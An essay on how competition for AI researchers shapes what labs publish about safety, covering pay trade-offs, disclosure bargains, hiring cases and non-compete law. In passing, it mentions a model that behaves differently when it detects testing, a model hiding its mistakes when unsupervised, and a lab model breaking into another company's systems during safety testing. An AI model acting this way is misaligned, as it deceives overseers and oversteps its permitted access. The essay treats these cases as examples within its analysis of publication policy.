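# How competition for researchers shapes what AI labs publish about safety

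## What AI labs publish and how the decision is made

AI labs are companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, that train the most advanced artificial intelligence models. They compete to hire researchers, and they decide which of those researchers' results to publish. Some results show how to make a model more capable, while others show how a model can cause harm or how to prevent it. Regulators, academics, customers and rival developers all have reasons to read the results about harm and prevention. Researchers have their own reasons to want to publish, since a scientist's reputation rests largely on published work. People disagree about whether competition for researchers leads labs to publish more or less of what they learn about safety.

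Few organisations outside industry have the models and computing power that AI companies use for this research. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) focuses on companies whose models take tens of millions of dollars' worth of computation to train. According to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its yearly AI Index, industry produced over 90% of notable models in 2025, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, size, data volume or training time of several of their largest systems. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI says that some safety research needs advanced models and computing power that independent researchers often lack. If a lab doesn't publish a result from such research, outsiders may not be able to discover it independently.

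### Safety research and capabilities research

Capabilities research aims to enable models to do more, or to do the same things more cheaply. Safety research aims to find or reduce harm from AI systems, including harm from models that act against their developers' intentions. Alignment, one part of safety, is the problem of making a model act as its developers intend.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divides the company's work into capabilities research, "alignment capabilities" and "alignment science". Alignment capabilities work develops new training methods that make models more helpful, honest and harmless. Alignment science tests whether those methods worked and whether they will still work on stronger models. Anthropic wrote there that it generally does not publish capabilities research, because it does not want to speed up capabilities progress.

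Other definitions include different work. Delaney and colleagues count only technical work that makes large-scale accidents or misuse less likely. *Hello World*, the first post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, repeats the company's definition, "enabling AI's positive impacts by mitigating the negative ones". A good deal of ordinary product improvement would fit that definition.

The hardest cases are dual-use results, which serve both safety and capabilities. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard example. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, had learned to continue text and often failed to do what a user asked. Fortune (2022) reported that, when asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might produce similar requests about climate change or the big bang instead of an explanation. Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI, treated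 this as an alignment problem because the model could write the explanation but did not do what the person wanted. In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. Developers train a second model to predict those judgements, then adjust the language model so that its answers score well. The adjusted model is less likely to insult a user and is also a far better product.

Anthropic acknowledged that people in the field often debate whether RLHF is safety research, and said that it is. Later safety methods built on it, more honest models can help with alignment research, and a safety method that also makes models more valuable gives developers a reason to invest in safety. Comparing how openly labs publish safety and capabilities research is still hard. Delaney and colleagues, who say there is no clear boundary between the two, found 80 safety papers from Anthropic, Google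 DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest group, 31 papers, concerned better use of human feedback. Counting all of those as capabilities research would leave 49 safety papers.

"Dual use" can also mean that the same result helps with both protection and misuse. For example, a paper on how users get around a model's safeguards helps both the engineers who fix the safeguards and the people who want to break them.

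### Forms of release

A lab can publish a result in several forms, which differ in how much a reader can check. A conference paper describes a method and its experiments in some detail, and outside reviewers read it before it appears. A preprint is the same kind of document, but the authors post it themselves without waiting for review, so it comes out months sooner and records the date of their claim to the discovery.

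Blog posts take less work than full papers. OpenAI described its alignment blog as a "lab notebook" for ideas too early, too narrow or too fast-moving for a full paper, including work that it would not otherwise have published. In *Announcing OpenAI's alignment research blog* (2025), Bashkansky, a member of the company's alignment team, wrote that she had found more safety research than she expected when she joined, but that it "didn't really have a place to go" because much of it was too short or informal for the main company blog. A Google DeepMind researcher replied that a separate site does little for readers and mainly attaches the company's brand to the work. The blog's first post ends with a hiring notice.

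A lab publishes a system card with a new model, reporting how the model did on tests for dangerous abilities and misbehaviour and which safeguards the lab added. Readers learn about a product they can use, but seldom enough to repeat the tests. An incident report describes something that has already gone wrong. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) notes that in August 2026 Meta became the third major lab to disclose that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during safety testing. A lab probably has less freedom over such a report than over a paper, because the other company also knows about the event.

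Labs also invite outside evaluators, who may want to publish their findings, to examine their models. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what these evaluators publish, out of concern that the findings could reveal trade secrets.

### How a result passes through review

Publication review is a lab's internal process for deciding whether, when and in what form to publish a result. Practice differs between labs, and much of what outsiders know about it comes from staff who have talked to reporters. An invented case shows the usual decision points. Suppose a team finds that its lab's newest model behaves well when it detects that it is being tested and worse when it does not.

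Researchers normally propose release. They first have to decide whether the result is worth writing up, and many results probably stop here because, as Delaney and colleagues mention, a paper is a lot of work. If the team goes ahead, it writes a draft and asks for approval.

Managers and reviewers from other parts of the company can then object. One may worry that describing how the team trained the model would help a competitor. A security specialist may fear that the paper shows attackers when the model's safeguards are weak. Someone else may raise what a foreign government could do with the research, and a colleague who sells the model may simply dislike the headline. Each can ask the researchers to cut a passage, wait, or drop the paper. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind often had to convince several staff members, and "strategic" papers on generative AI waited six months, according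 to the Financial Times report excerpted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025).

The labs' public promises allow them to withhold research. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* commits the company to sharing alignment research openly "when it's safe to do so", so that every developer can use the best techniques, but the company judges what is safe. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, a literature review with advice for labs, proposes a more formal process in which a board with members from the safety and security teams considers catastrophic risks and authors complete a risk questionnaire before publication. The lab would also store its findings in a private, time-stamped repository, which could later prove who found something first but would not give anyone else access to the findings.

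If the reviewers refuse to approve a paper, the public usually never learns that there was a result. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the reviewers refused because the result posed a security risk or because it was embarrassing.

### Why scientists want to publish and why firms let them

The classic account of the scientist's side comes from the sociologist Robert Merton. In *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942) he named four norms that scientists hold one another to:

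- Universalism: scientists judge a claim by impersonal standards, whoever makes it.
- Communism, in a sense that has nothing to do with party politics: findings belong to the whole community.
- Disinterestedness: whatever a scientist's private motives, the scrutiny of expert colleagues makes it costly to bend results for personal gain.
- Organized skepticism: scientists suspend judgement until they have examined the evidence and the logic.

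Under the norm of common ownership, scientists must publish to get credit. They give up any exclusive right to use what they discover and receive only recognition in return, which colleagues cannot give for work they have not seen. This is why scientists have quarrelled bitterly over who came first, as Newton and Leibniz did over the calculus. Merton observed that other scientists admired the talent of Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century natural philosopher, but for the same reason regarded it as a failing that he left important discoveries unpublished, although he gained nothing by doing so.

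Merton noted that this norm was incompatible with treating technology as private property, and he quoted an 1897 American court ruling that an inventor may withhold an invention from the public. A researcher at an AI lab is subject to both the norm and property rights. The employer controls the results, but peers and future employers give credit mainly for work they can read.

Firms that profit from secrecy still have reasons to publish. *Why do firms publish* (Rotolo, Camerani and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 164 studies and sorted these reasons into five groups. The most frequent, in 35.4% of the studies, was access to outside knowledge, because academics share data and early results with people who share in return. The second, at 33.5%, was attracting and keeping researchers. Publishing lets staff show what they can do and build up contacts, it gives managers an easy way to compare them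 with researchers elsewhere, and some scientists accept lower pay in exchange for being allowed to publish. Firms also publish to build a reputation (26.8%), to stop rivals from patenting an idea (20.7%) and to help sell products (17.1%). The percentages measure how often scholars raised each reason, not how strongly it influences a firm.

Economists have often described a firm's decision to publish as a bargain between managers who fear imitation and scientists who want openness. Publishing also carries another risk for the employer, because a good paper brings its author to the attention of other employers. *Bread Upon the Waters* (Shvadron, 2025) adds a benefit this account omits, which is that a firm can use the research outsiders build on its papers. In 1986 two IBM researchers discovered a material that conducts electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures. The sixteen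 IBM patents that cited their paper were worth about $146 million to the company. Another 563 IBM patents, which cited other people's follow-on work, were worth about $1.9 billion.

Shvadron studied listed American firms from 1990 to 2012 to test whether outside attention to a firm's research leads it to invest more in science. Promising discoveries attract both attention and company money, so a correlation between the two would not show that one causes the other. The study therefore relied on the near-random way journals group papers into issues. Papers that happened to share an issue with work by famous authors drew more readers and more follow-on research. The firms that published those papers went on to invest more in science and kept more of their researchers, contrary to the fear that publication mainly helps people leave. It is uncertain how far these findings apply to AI labs. The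 benefits were larger where firms owned patents or other intellectual property in the area, whereas a lab's advantage may lie in a training method that a competitor could copy within weeks of reading about it.

### Amount, topic and finding

Arguments about openness often run together three questions: how much a lab publishes, on which topics, and with which findings.

The amount of safety research a lab publishes is the easiest aspect of its publishing to measure and advertise. Google's *AI Responsibility Update* (2025) cites "300+" papers on responsibility and safety as evidence of the company's conduct. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared five companies with six universities and counted 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 on generative AI, about one in eight. Any such total depends on how the counter defines safety.

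Strauss and colleagues found that corporate research increasingly concentrates on problems that arise before a model reaches its users. Delaney and colleagues sorted the labs' safety papers by topic and found that 24% dealt with mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a model's internal numbers represent. Only one described building deliberately misbehaving models to study them, and none dealt with keeping control of a model that might be working against its developer. The count ends in July 2024 and does not distinguish topics that labs neglected from topics they studied without publishing the results. Delaney and colleagues suspect this difference matters, since interpretability is fairly harmless to publish while some work on defending models against attack is not.

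Outsiders have the most difficulty judging whether a lab publishes its findings selectively, because the evidence would have to include papers that never appeared. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports staff claims that the company held back work showing weaker performance by Google's own models, and also work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's. The number of safety papers a lab publishes doesn't show how selective it is, since a lab could double its output and still suppress every embarrassing result, or publish rarely and include unfavorable ones.

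### Four views of what competition for researchers does

One view is that labs publish safety work to attract researchers. People who want to reduce harm from AI also want others to read and use their work, so a lab that lets them publish can hire and keep them more easily.

The opposite view is that competition for researchers makes labs publish less, because rivals can learn from a paper what to copy and whom to hire, and because a lab that pays researchers enough doesn't also have to offer them the right to publish.

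Others see safety papers mainly as advertising to customers and regulators as well as recruits. A lab with that motive would favour work that makes it look good, and might end up safetywashing, which means presenting capabilities research or publicity as progress on safety.

The remaining view is that hiring plays only a small part in what labs publish. On this view, labs withhold what could help attackers or speed up a dangerous race, and they release what their own commitments or the law require.

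## The view that labs publish safety work to attract researchers

On this view, permission to publish is a job benefit. A lab that offers it can hire researchers for less money, or win them from a rival that offers the same salary but requires secrecy. Safety researchers also want other labs to use their methods. Their employer often loses little by publishing these methods, because a better test for deception mostly helps a rival make its product safer, whereas a cheaper way to train models could help the rival cut its costs.

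If labs publish safety work to attract researchers, we would expect them to publish it more freely than capabilities research, and to publish more of it when safety researchers are harder to hire. Most of the evidence that scientists accept lower pay in exchange for being allowed to publish comes from chemists and biologists who worked for companies long before AI labs existed.

### Publishing in industrial laboratories

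In December 1926 Charles Stine, who ran DuPont's chemical department, asked the company's executive committee to fund "pure science", meaning research with no product in view. According to David Hounshell and John Smith's history of DuPont's research, *Science and Corporate Strategy* (1988), Stine expected published papers to bring the company prestige. He thought the chance to do pioneering work would raise morale and make it easier to recruit chemists with doctorates, and that DuPont could trade its findings for news of research elsewhere. He thought practical applications might follow too, but considered the other reasons sufficient. Rotolo and colleagues found much the same motives in the modern literature on why firms publish.

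Stine got his money in 1927 and found that established professors would not come. He turned to younger chemists, among them Wallace Carothers, an instructor at Harvard who hesitated before joining in 1928. DuPont let Carothers publish his general research, and his papers on how small molecules link into long chains made him a leading figure in polymer chemistry. His group made the first nylon in 1935, but DuPont did not announce it until October 1938, after it had secured patents that barred rivals from copying it.

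The sociologist William Kornhauser's *Scientists in Industry* (1962) gave the standard account of why companies make such concessions. He argued that scientific training teaches people to pick problems for their scientific interest and to value the judgement of colleagues elsewhere. A company wants useful results and expects its staff to accept managers' judgement. Scientists in industry therefore feel a conflict between loyalty to their profession and to their employer. Kornhauser expected neither side to win. Companies accommodated their scientists by letting them publish and attend conferences, and by creating a separate promotion ladder for those who did not want to become managers.

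Later scholars doubted that most industrial scientists had ever felt this conflict. Barry Barnes, in *Making Out in Industrial Research* (1971), argued that many science graduates who went into industry had never absorbed the academic values that were supposed to cause it. They wanted interesting work and a good salary, and they adapted to what their employers asked. In *The Scientific Life* (2008), Steven Shapin drew on research managers' and industrial scientists' writings about their own work to describe people who found industry a congenial place to do science. He suggested that academic sociologists had projected their own values onto them.

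This objection limits the view but doesn't refute it. If most scientists don't mind secrecy, a company can fill most of its posts without allowing anyone to publish. It needs to offer publication only when the people it most wants object to secrecy. Barnes's point about who goes into industry may even support the view in the case of AI safety. Many people choose safety work because they worry about what AI could do to the world, and a lab recruiting from that group will more often find that candidates want to share their results than a lab recruiting chip designers will.

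### Stern's study of job offers

Scientists who value publishing should accept less money for a job that allows it, so the difference in pay can be used to measure how much they value it. Economists call this difference a compensating differential. Stern (2004) tried to measure it among biologists in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*

Stern began from two effects that push pay in opposite directions. The preference effect is that scientists like taking part in open science, so firms that allow it can pay them less. The productivity effect is that a firm whose scientists publish and mix with outsiders hears about discoveries sooner and earns more from its research. Its scientists may then demand a share of the extra profit, which would raise their pay. Companies at the time disagreed about the value of publishing. Genentech, a biotechnology firm, ran its laboratories much like a university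 department and promoted people based on their reputation outside the company, while an executive at another company said publishing wasted time his staff could spend looking for drugs.

In Stern's model, the pay of a scientist of ability γ is

wage = γβ₀ + γ(φβ − α)S

where S is 1 if the firm allows open science and 0 if it does not. The first term is what the scientist would earn at a closed firm. In the second, α is the value she puts on open science, β is the productivity gain to the firm, and φ is the fraction of that gain she can bargain for. Open firms pay less when α is larger than φβ.

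Differences in ability make it hard to see in ordinary salary data how much pay scientists give up in order to publish. Able scientists gain more from publishing, because a few people get most of the credit in science, and firms that can attract able scientists gain more from openness. Open firms therefore tend to employ better scientists, who would earn more anywhere.

Suppose a strong biologist could earn $90,000 at a closed firm or $72,000 at an open one that lets her publish, and a weaker biologist could earn $60,000 or $48,000. Either would earn 20% less at the open firm. But if the strong biologist takes the open job and the weaker one takes the closed job, an economist who sees only the jobs they hold would see the open firm paying 20% more, $72,000 compared with $60,000.

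Stern asked people about the job offers they had turned down as well as the ones they took. Between June 1998 and June 1999, he surveyed biologists with doctorates who were looking for permanent research posts, many of them at the end of postdoctoral fellowships. His main sample contained 66 people with 166 offers. For each offer, they reported the salary, whether they could publish in journals, how strongly the employer encouraged it, and whether they could continue their existing research. Comparing offers made to the same person meant that differences in ability between people couldn't explain the differences between those offers.

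Across all the offers, jobs that allowed publishing paid about 3% more, a difference not statistically distinguishable from zero. When Stern compared only offers made to the same person, jobs that allowed publishing paid about a quarter less (the coefficient on the logarithm of salary was −0.27, and his summary gives the discount as 25%). That is some $15,000 a year on the average offer of about $62,000.

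That well-known figure is uncertain for two reasons. First, many of the offers came from universities and hospitals, which differ from companies in more than their publishing policies. When Stern controlled for the type of employer, the coefficient shrank to −0.18. When he dropped academic offers, it shrank to −0.14, or about 13% less pay, and was only marginally significant. This last estimate is more relevant to AI labs, which compete for staff largely with one another. Second, employers allowed publication in 91% of the offers, so the estimate depends on only about ten offers that forbade it.

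The biologists may have accepted lower pay for more than the chance to publish. Jobs that let people continue their own research also paid less, with a coefficient of −0.25. When Stern included permission to publish, encouragement to publish, freedom to continue research and equipment quality in one regression, the coefficient on permission shrank to −0.06, indistinguishable from zero, while the coefficient on continuing research was −0.17. A lab might therefore keep some of its scientists content by letting them choose their problems, even if it publishes few of their results.

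The 2004 version of *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, published in *Management Science*, reports the same negative relationship between pay and openness. The relationship also holds for non-academic offers, and still appears only in comparisons of offers to the same person. The abstract no longer gives a 25% discount. Williams (2015), in *Scientific workforce*, lecture notes for economics students at MIT, puts the published version's discount at about 20%, based on 164 offers to 66 people.

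Williams also points out that Stern's results do not show why scientists accept lower pay. They may enjoy taking part in open science, or they may be building a record that will help them get a better job later. An AI lab would save on salaries either way. But a researcher thinking of her next job will want to publish whatever impresses employers, and a clever capabilities paper may do that better than a safety paper. To explain why labs would publish safety work in particular, the view needs a third motive, which is that researchers want their results to reduce harm. Stern's survey of biologists in the 1990s could not test this. Later surveys also show that scientists differ greatly in how much they value publishing.

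Stern calculated that a company paying its scientists 20% less could employ nearly 15% more scientists of the same ability, if salaries made up two-thirds of its research spending. AI labs spend a much larger share of their research budgets on computing, so paying 20% less would free up less of those budgets. They might care more about which researchers accept their offers than about saving on salaries.

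### A bargain over disclosure

Stern compared open jobs with closed ones, but even an open firm decides result by result what to release. *Contracting over the disclosure of scientific knowledge* (Gans, Murray and Stern, 2017) models that decision as a bargain between the firm and the researcher. They can agree to keep a discovery secret, patent it, publish it, or both patent and publish it. Economists call the last option a patent-paper pair.

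In a simplified version without patents, let b be the monetary value the researcher places on publishing a result, and let L be the profit the firm loses when rivals read it. Because the researcher and the firm can adjust her pay, they do best to choose the option with the larger combined value and divide the gain. They publish if b is greater than L, and her pay falls by an amount between L, the least the firm will accept, and b, the most she will give up.

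Suppose, again with invented numbers, that publishing is worth $20,000 to the researcher and costs the firm $12,000. The joint gain is $8,000. If they split it equally, her pay falls by $16,000 and each is $4,000 better off. If publishing would cost the firm $30,000, no pay cut could make both better off, and the firm would keep the result secret even though she wants to publish it.

The size of the pay discount depends on how much scientists value publishing, but also on how much the firm loses by letting them publish and on which side has more bargaining power. If a lab loses nothing by publishing a paper and several labs want to hire its author, she may publish without giving up any pay. A small discount among AI safety researchers would therefore be consistent with a strong wish to publish.

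Patents affect a firm's decision to publish because they both protect and disclose an invention. A firm with a patent can sue copiers, so publishing is less risky. Rivals can also learn a good deal about the invention from the patent itself, so a paper on the same discovery reveals less that is new. Gans and colleagues conclude that patents and papers can work as complements, and that stronger patent protection could in some conditions make firms more open. DuPont's chemists had such protection. Patents help AI labs less, since a lab can rarely tell whether a competitor has privately used its training method. Under the model, labs therefore have a reason to keep capabilities results secret, but can publish a safety result without a patent if disclosing it does them little harm.

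One difficulty in practice is that researchers agree to their pay before anyone knows what they will find. A lab can hire someone for less by promising that she may publish, then refuse when a result turns out to be damaging, after it has already benefited from her lower salary. The lab is restrained by the effect on future hiring, since colleagues hear about refusals and talk to friends at other labs. But one blocked paper among fifty may do little harm to a lab's reputation, and a recruiter could still truthfully say that people publish there.

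### A publication rule with invented numbers

The argument so far amounts to a simple rule. A lab publishes a result when

pay saved + value of recruits attracted > profit lost to rivals

"Pay saved" is what the lab expects to save on salaries because staff and applicants know it releases results like this one. "Profit lost to rivals" includes profit lost when competitors copy the result and take sales from the lab, and when customers read it and move to a competitor.

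In a hypothetical example, three teams at a lab each produce a result. The first finds a way to train models at two-thirds of the usual cost. The second finds a training method that halves how often models mislead their users. The third finds that the lab's best-selling model conceals its mistakes when it works unsupervised. The figures below are invented and are in millions of dollars.

| Result | Pay saved | Recruits attracted | Profit lost to rivals | Decision |
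|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper training method (capabilities) | 1 | 3 | 40 | Withhold |
| Method that reduces deception (favourable safety) | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | Publish |
| Best-selling model hides mistakes (embarrassing safety) | 1 | 1.5 | 12 | Withhold |

The cheaper training method would attract the most recruits, but competitors could use it at once. The method that reduces deception attracts slightly fewer, but sharing it does almost no harm to the lab's business, so the lab releases it. The third result, a bad finding about a product on sale, is as much safety research as the second, and the researchers who produced it may be even more eager to publish it. The lab withholds it because customers would leave. Under this rule, the lab publishes safety research only when disclosure does little harm to its business.

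In this example, competition for researchers can lead a lab to publish bad news, but only if it is very strong. If competition doubled the first two columns, all three decisions would stay the same. If it multiplied them by five, the lab would publish the embarrassing finding, because the benefit of 12.5 would just exceed the loss of 12. The lab would still keep the training method secret, because the benefit would be 20 and the loss 40.

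The lab can also change the result until it passes. If the third team repeats its experiment on a model that the lab has already retired, it would keep most of the scientific credit and the lost sales might fall from 12 to 1, so the lab would publish. Readers would learn that models can hide their mistakes, but not that the model they are paying for does. A team could similarly change a capabilities result by reporting how well the new model performs and leaving out how it was trained.

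The rule doesn't fit well when a result is useful for both safety and sales. Reinforcement learning from human feedback made models less harmful and much easier to sell, so publishing it attracted many researchers but also put a lot of profit at risk. OpenAI published its method for training language models this way in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's success made the method's commercial value clear. A lab that had known that value in advance might not have published.

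### Apple, DeepSeek and OpenAI

People have linked hiring to openness in several cases in the AI industry. These cases differ in whether they show why a company shared its research or whether sharing it led to any hires.

For years Apple let its AI staff publish almost nothing. In October 2015 Bloomberg reported that university researchers thought this secrecy was deterring the people Apple wanted to hire. A year later the company hired Ruslan Salakhutdinov, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, as its director of AI research. In December 2016 he told a large machine-learning conference in Barcelona that Apple's researchers could now publish. Within weeks the company published its first AI paper, on using artificial images to train systems that recognise real ones.

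The paper shows that the policy took effect. Observers have mostly inferred the recruiting motive, although the order of events supports it. Salakhutdinov may have made the change a condition of joining, or Apple may have already decided to publish its research and then looked for an academic to lead the effort. Showing that the policy attracted researchers would require comparing the people who accepted and refused Apple's offers before and after December 2016. Apple's announcement also concerned AI research in general and did not single out safety.

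Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese lab DeepSeek, has given attracting researchers as a reason to publish. In a July 2024 interview with the business outlet 36Kr, he said that the company lost nothing by publishing papers and releasing models, and that technical people feel a great sense of achievement when others follow their work. He saw DeepSeek's team as its lasting advantage and thought that openness gave the company cultural appeal. In January 2025, DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 for anyone to download, with a paper describing how it had trained the model.

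Liang's remarks explain a policy the company actually followed, which makes them more credible than a slogan on a careers page. They are still a founder's public account of his own motives, and they don't measure how many people joined because of the papers. His claim that DeepSeek loses nothing by publishing also reflects its position at the time, since a lab that is trying to catch up has fewer secrets that the leaders want. DeepSeek mainly shared capabilities research, so while its example supports the idea that openness can help recruitment, it counts against the idea that this favours safety work in particular.

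OpenAI's early emails are the most direct evidence of motive, because the founders wrote them privately and at the time. On 2 January 2016, three weeks after the company launched as a non-profit, its research director, Ilya Sutskever, emailed Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman about an article on a "hard takeoff", a very sudden leap in what AI can do. According to the copy on Internal Tech Emails, a site that collects such correspondence, he argued that releasing everything could help someone unscrupulous build an unsafe system, so OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He added that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy" for "recruitment purposes" in the short and possibly the medium term.

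The email became public because Musk later sued the company, in a case that a jury rejected in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). OpenAI (2024) quoted the email in a March 2024 post, *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, to show that Musk, who had replied "Yup", had known the company would not always share its science. The quotation in the body of the post stops just before the words about recruitment, but The Independent's *OpenAI fight spills out into public as company releases emails* reported them from the released correspondence.

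Sutskever's reasoning closely fits the publication rule. He thought openness was worthwhile while OpenAI needed researchers and had little to lose, but would become less so as its results grew more powerful. However, his reason for closing was danger, whereas the rule is based on lost profit. OpenAI's 2018 Charter likewise expected safety concerns to reduce the company's publishing. The email is evidence against the view in one respect, because Sutskever saw recruitment as a reason to share everything, without singling out safety papers, and safety as a reason to share less.

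It is harder to say whether openness did attract people to OpenAI, though the founding team provides some testimony. Large technology companies tried to outbid the new lab in late 2015. Wojciech Zaremba, one of its first researchers, said that the offers he received, at two or three times his market value, put him off. OpenAI did not match such offers, and it promised researchers work that was free of product deadlines and that they could eventually share. Nine of the ten researchers whom Brockman most wanted agreed to join. This looks like the trade that Stern measured. But Sutskever, who turned down a strong offer from Google, credited the quality of the group and the company's mission, and OpenAI's founders were offering good pay too. These accounts don't show how many of the nine would have joined a lab with the same colleagues and mission that did not share its results.

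In January 2018 Brockman, who was by then running OpenAI day to day with Sutskever, wrote in an email that "our biggest tool is the moral high ground." OpenAI (2024) released the email in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. Brockman said that to keep the moral high ground, OpenAI had to put more effort into safety than the "fig leaf" Musk had noticed at other institutions, and had to be seen as doing the research community some good. He did not give hiring as a reason, although the same email planned for a staff of 900 by the end of 2020.

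Brockman also reported that OpenAI did not encourage its researchers to write papers, and so did not count conference acceptances, but he thought it had the most talented team in the field. A lab could apparently gain a reputation for openness and serious intentions without pressing its staff to publish. Of the people who were leaving, he said, "We lose people on comp currently, but pretty much only on comp."

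## The view that competition for researchers makes labs publish less

Brockman's remark that OpenAI lost people almost only over pay suggests that publishing has a cost the publication rule leaves out. Other employers can see who wrote a good paper, and some make those researchers offers. The lab must then pay them more or lose them. On this view, stronger competition for researchers gives a lab more reason to keep their work private. This applies to safety research too, because a paper on detecting deception shows its authors' skill as clearly as a paper on cheaper training does.

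### A paper shows rivals whom to hire

Economists first worked out this argument for promotions. In *Job Assignments, Signalling, and Efficiency* (1984), Michael Waldman considered an employer that learns how able its workers are while other firms see only which jobs they hold. When the employer promotes someone, other firms infer that she is able and bid for her, so the employer has to raise her pay by more than the new job would justify. It promotes too few people as a result, and some able workers stay in jobs that underuse their ability.

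Paul Milgrom and Sharon Oster added in *Job Discrimination, Market Forces, and the Invisibility Hypothesis* (1987) that outsiders can judge some workers more easily than others. "Visibles" have credentials or contacts that make their ability known whatever job they hold. "Invisibles" do not, so employers can profit by keeping talented ones in junior posts. Milgrom and Oster used this to explain how discrimination against women and minorities could survive in a competitive market, since a rival could profit from hiring underpaid talent only if it knew whom to hire.

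Suppose, using invented figures, that a researcher adds $3 million a year to her lab's profits but would add $2.7 million at a rival, because she would have to learn new code and get to know new colleagues. Rivals who cannot tell her from an average researcher offer $1 million, so her lab can keep her for about that and gain $2 million. Once a paper shows what she can do, rivals will bid up to $2.7 million. The lab can still outbid them, but its gain falls to $0.3 million. The paper has cost the lab $1.7 million a year, even though she stayed and nobody copied the result.

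Outsiders probably learn more about a researcher from a paper than from a promotion, because they can read the work as well as see the name. Recruiters can also use the author list to find candidates, and some evidence suggests that papers at AI conferences lead to jobs at top firms. Eight people wrote *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the Google paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. All eight had left Google by 2023. According to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026), Google paid more than $2 billion to bring back one of them, Noam Shazeer, with part of his start-up's team, and then lost him to OpenAI in June 2026. Because the paper's success made its authors unusually famous, this example shows how much a company may pay for well-known researchers but is weak evidence of the effect of an ordinary paper.

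A lab could try to keep the scientific credit while hiding which researchers did the work, by publishing under the company's name alone. It would spend less on matching outside offers, but its researchers would accept only a smaller pay cut in exchange for publishing, because they would get no personal recognition.

Some evidence suggests that employers respond to what outsiders can see. Jed DeVaro and Waldman (2012), in *The Signaling Role of Promotions*, studied the personnel records of a financial services firm. Outsiders already rate people with advanced degrees highly, so a promotion should reveal less about them. The firm should therefore be more willing to promote them, and should give them smaller percentage pay rises when it does. The records broadly fitted both predictions. By the same reasoning, a lab would gain little by hiding a famous professor and more by hiding a gifted engineer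 who has never published.

The argument is weaker when applied to AI labs, for two reasons. First, researchers move between a handful of companies, and those who leave can tell their new employer which former colleagues are good, whether or not those colleagues have published. Second, recruits can anticipate that a lab will hide their ability from other employers. In Waldman's model, firms compete for beginners and bid up their starting pay by as much as they expect to gain later from hiding how good they are. A lab known for secrecy would likewise have to pay more at the start. Once it has hired someone, though, it still saves money by keeping other employers from learning how good she is.

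### Knowledge that leaves with people

A researcher who changes jobs also takes what she has learned with her. Her old employer can forbid her to copy files, but she will still remember which training methods failed. An employer can protect itself by making it harder for her to join a rival, or by limiting what she learns and what she may say.

A non-compete clause bars an employee from working for a competitor for some time after leaving. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters, has refused to enforce most such clauses since 1872. The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that this rule helped Silicon Valley overtake the technology firms around Boston, because engineers could freely take knowledge from one company to another. A 2023 California law, *Contracts in restraint of trade*, made clauses that are void under California law unenforceable wherever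 they were signed, and lets employees sue employers that try to enforce them.

A Californian lab therefore has more reason to restrict information inside the company. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had adopted "information tenting". While the company was developing its o1 model, staff had to check that a colleague belonged to the project before discussing it in shared parts of the office. The newspaper linked the tighter security mainly to fear of foreign spying, but the same restrictions limit what a departing employee can take to a rival. They also reduce the number of people who know enough to write a paper or to notice when a finding goes unpublished.

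Google DeepMind is based in London, where courts enforce a non-compete clause if the employer can show that it is reasonable. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) describes clauses that kept some staff, especially those working on the Gemini models, from joining rivals for months. Some senior researchers faced a year of "garden leave", in which an employee who has resigned is paid but does no work. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft and had an interest in hiring DeepMind staff, wrote that they contacted him every week "in despair" about their contracts. Google replied that its contracts were in line with market standards and that it used non-competes selectively to protect legitimate interests.

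Non-compete clauses can keep people in their jobs even when a court would not enforce them. The Department for Business and Trade's *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025) says that British workers may obey an unenforceable clause because they fear a lawsuit, in which the loser generally pays the winner's legal costs. The paper also predicts that some employers would respond to a ban by strengthening confidentiality clauses and sharing less information inside the company. A ban that made it easier for researchers to leave could therefore make AI labs more secretive.

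Britain may soon test this. Crane (2026) reported in *Legislation on Non-Compete Clauses* that the Prime Minister promised on 9 October 2026 to legislate so that the clauses no longer act as a "drag on innovation". The CMA, Britain's competition regulator, had backed a ban below a salary threshold and a time limit above it, which would leave highly paid researchers, such as those at DeepMind, still bound but for a shorter period. Ward-Brennan (2026), in *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory*, expects firms to use more garden leave instead. Law360's *Budget Offers Slim Clarity On UK's Employment Law Priorities* found that the Budget told employers little about what the limits would be.

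Non-competes do not seem to be a simple substitute for secrecy. They let DeepMind stop its researchers from taking results to competitors, which its Californian rivals could not do, yet in spring 2025 reporters described it as restricting papers as well. A likely reason is that a non-compete delays one researcher's move to one competitor, while a paper gives the result to every competitor at once.

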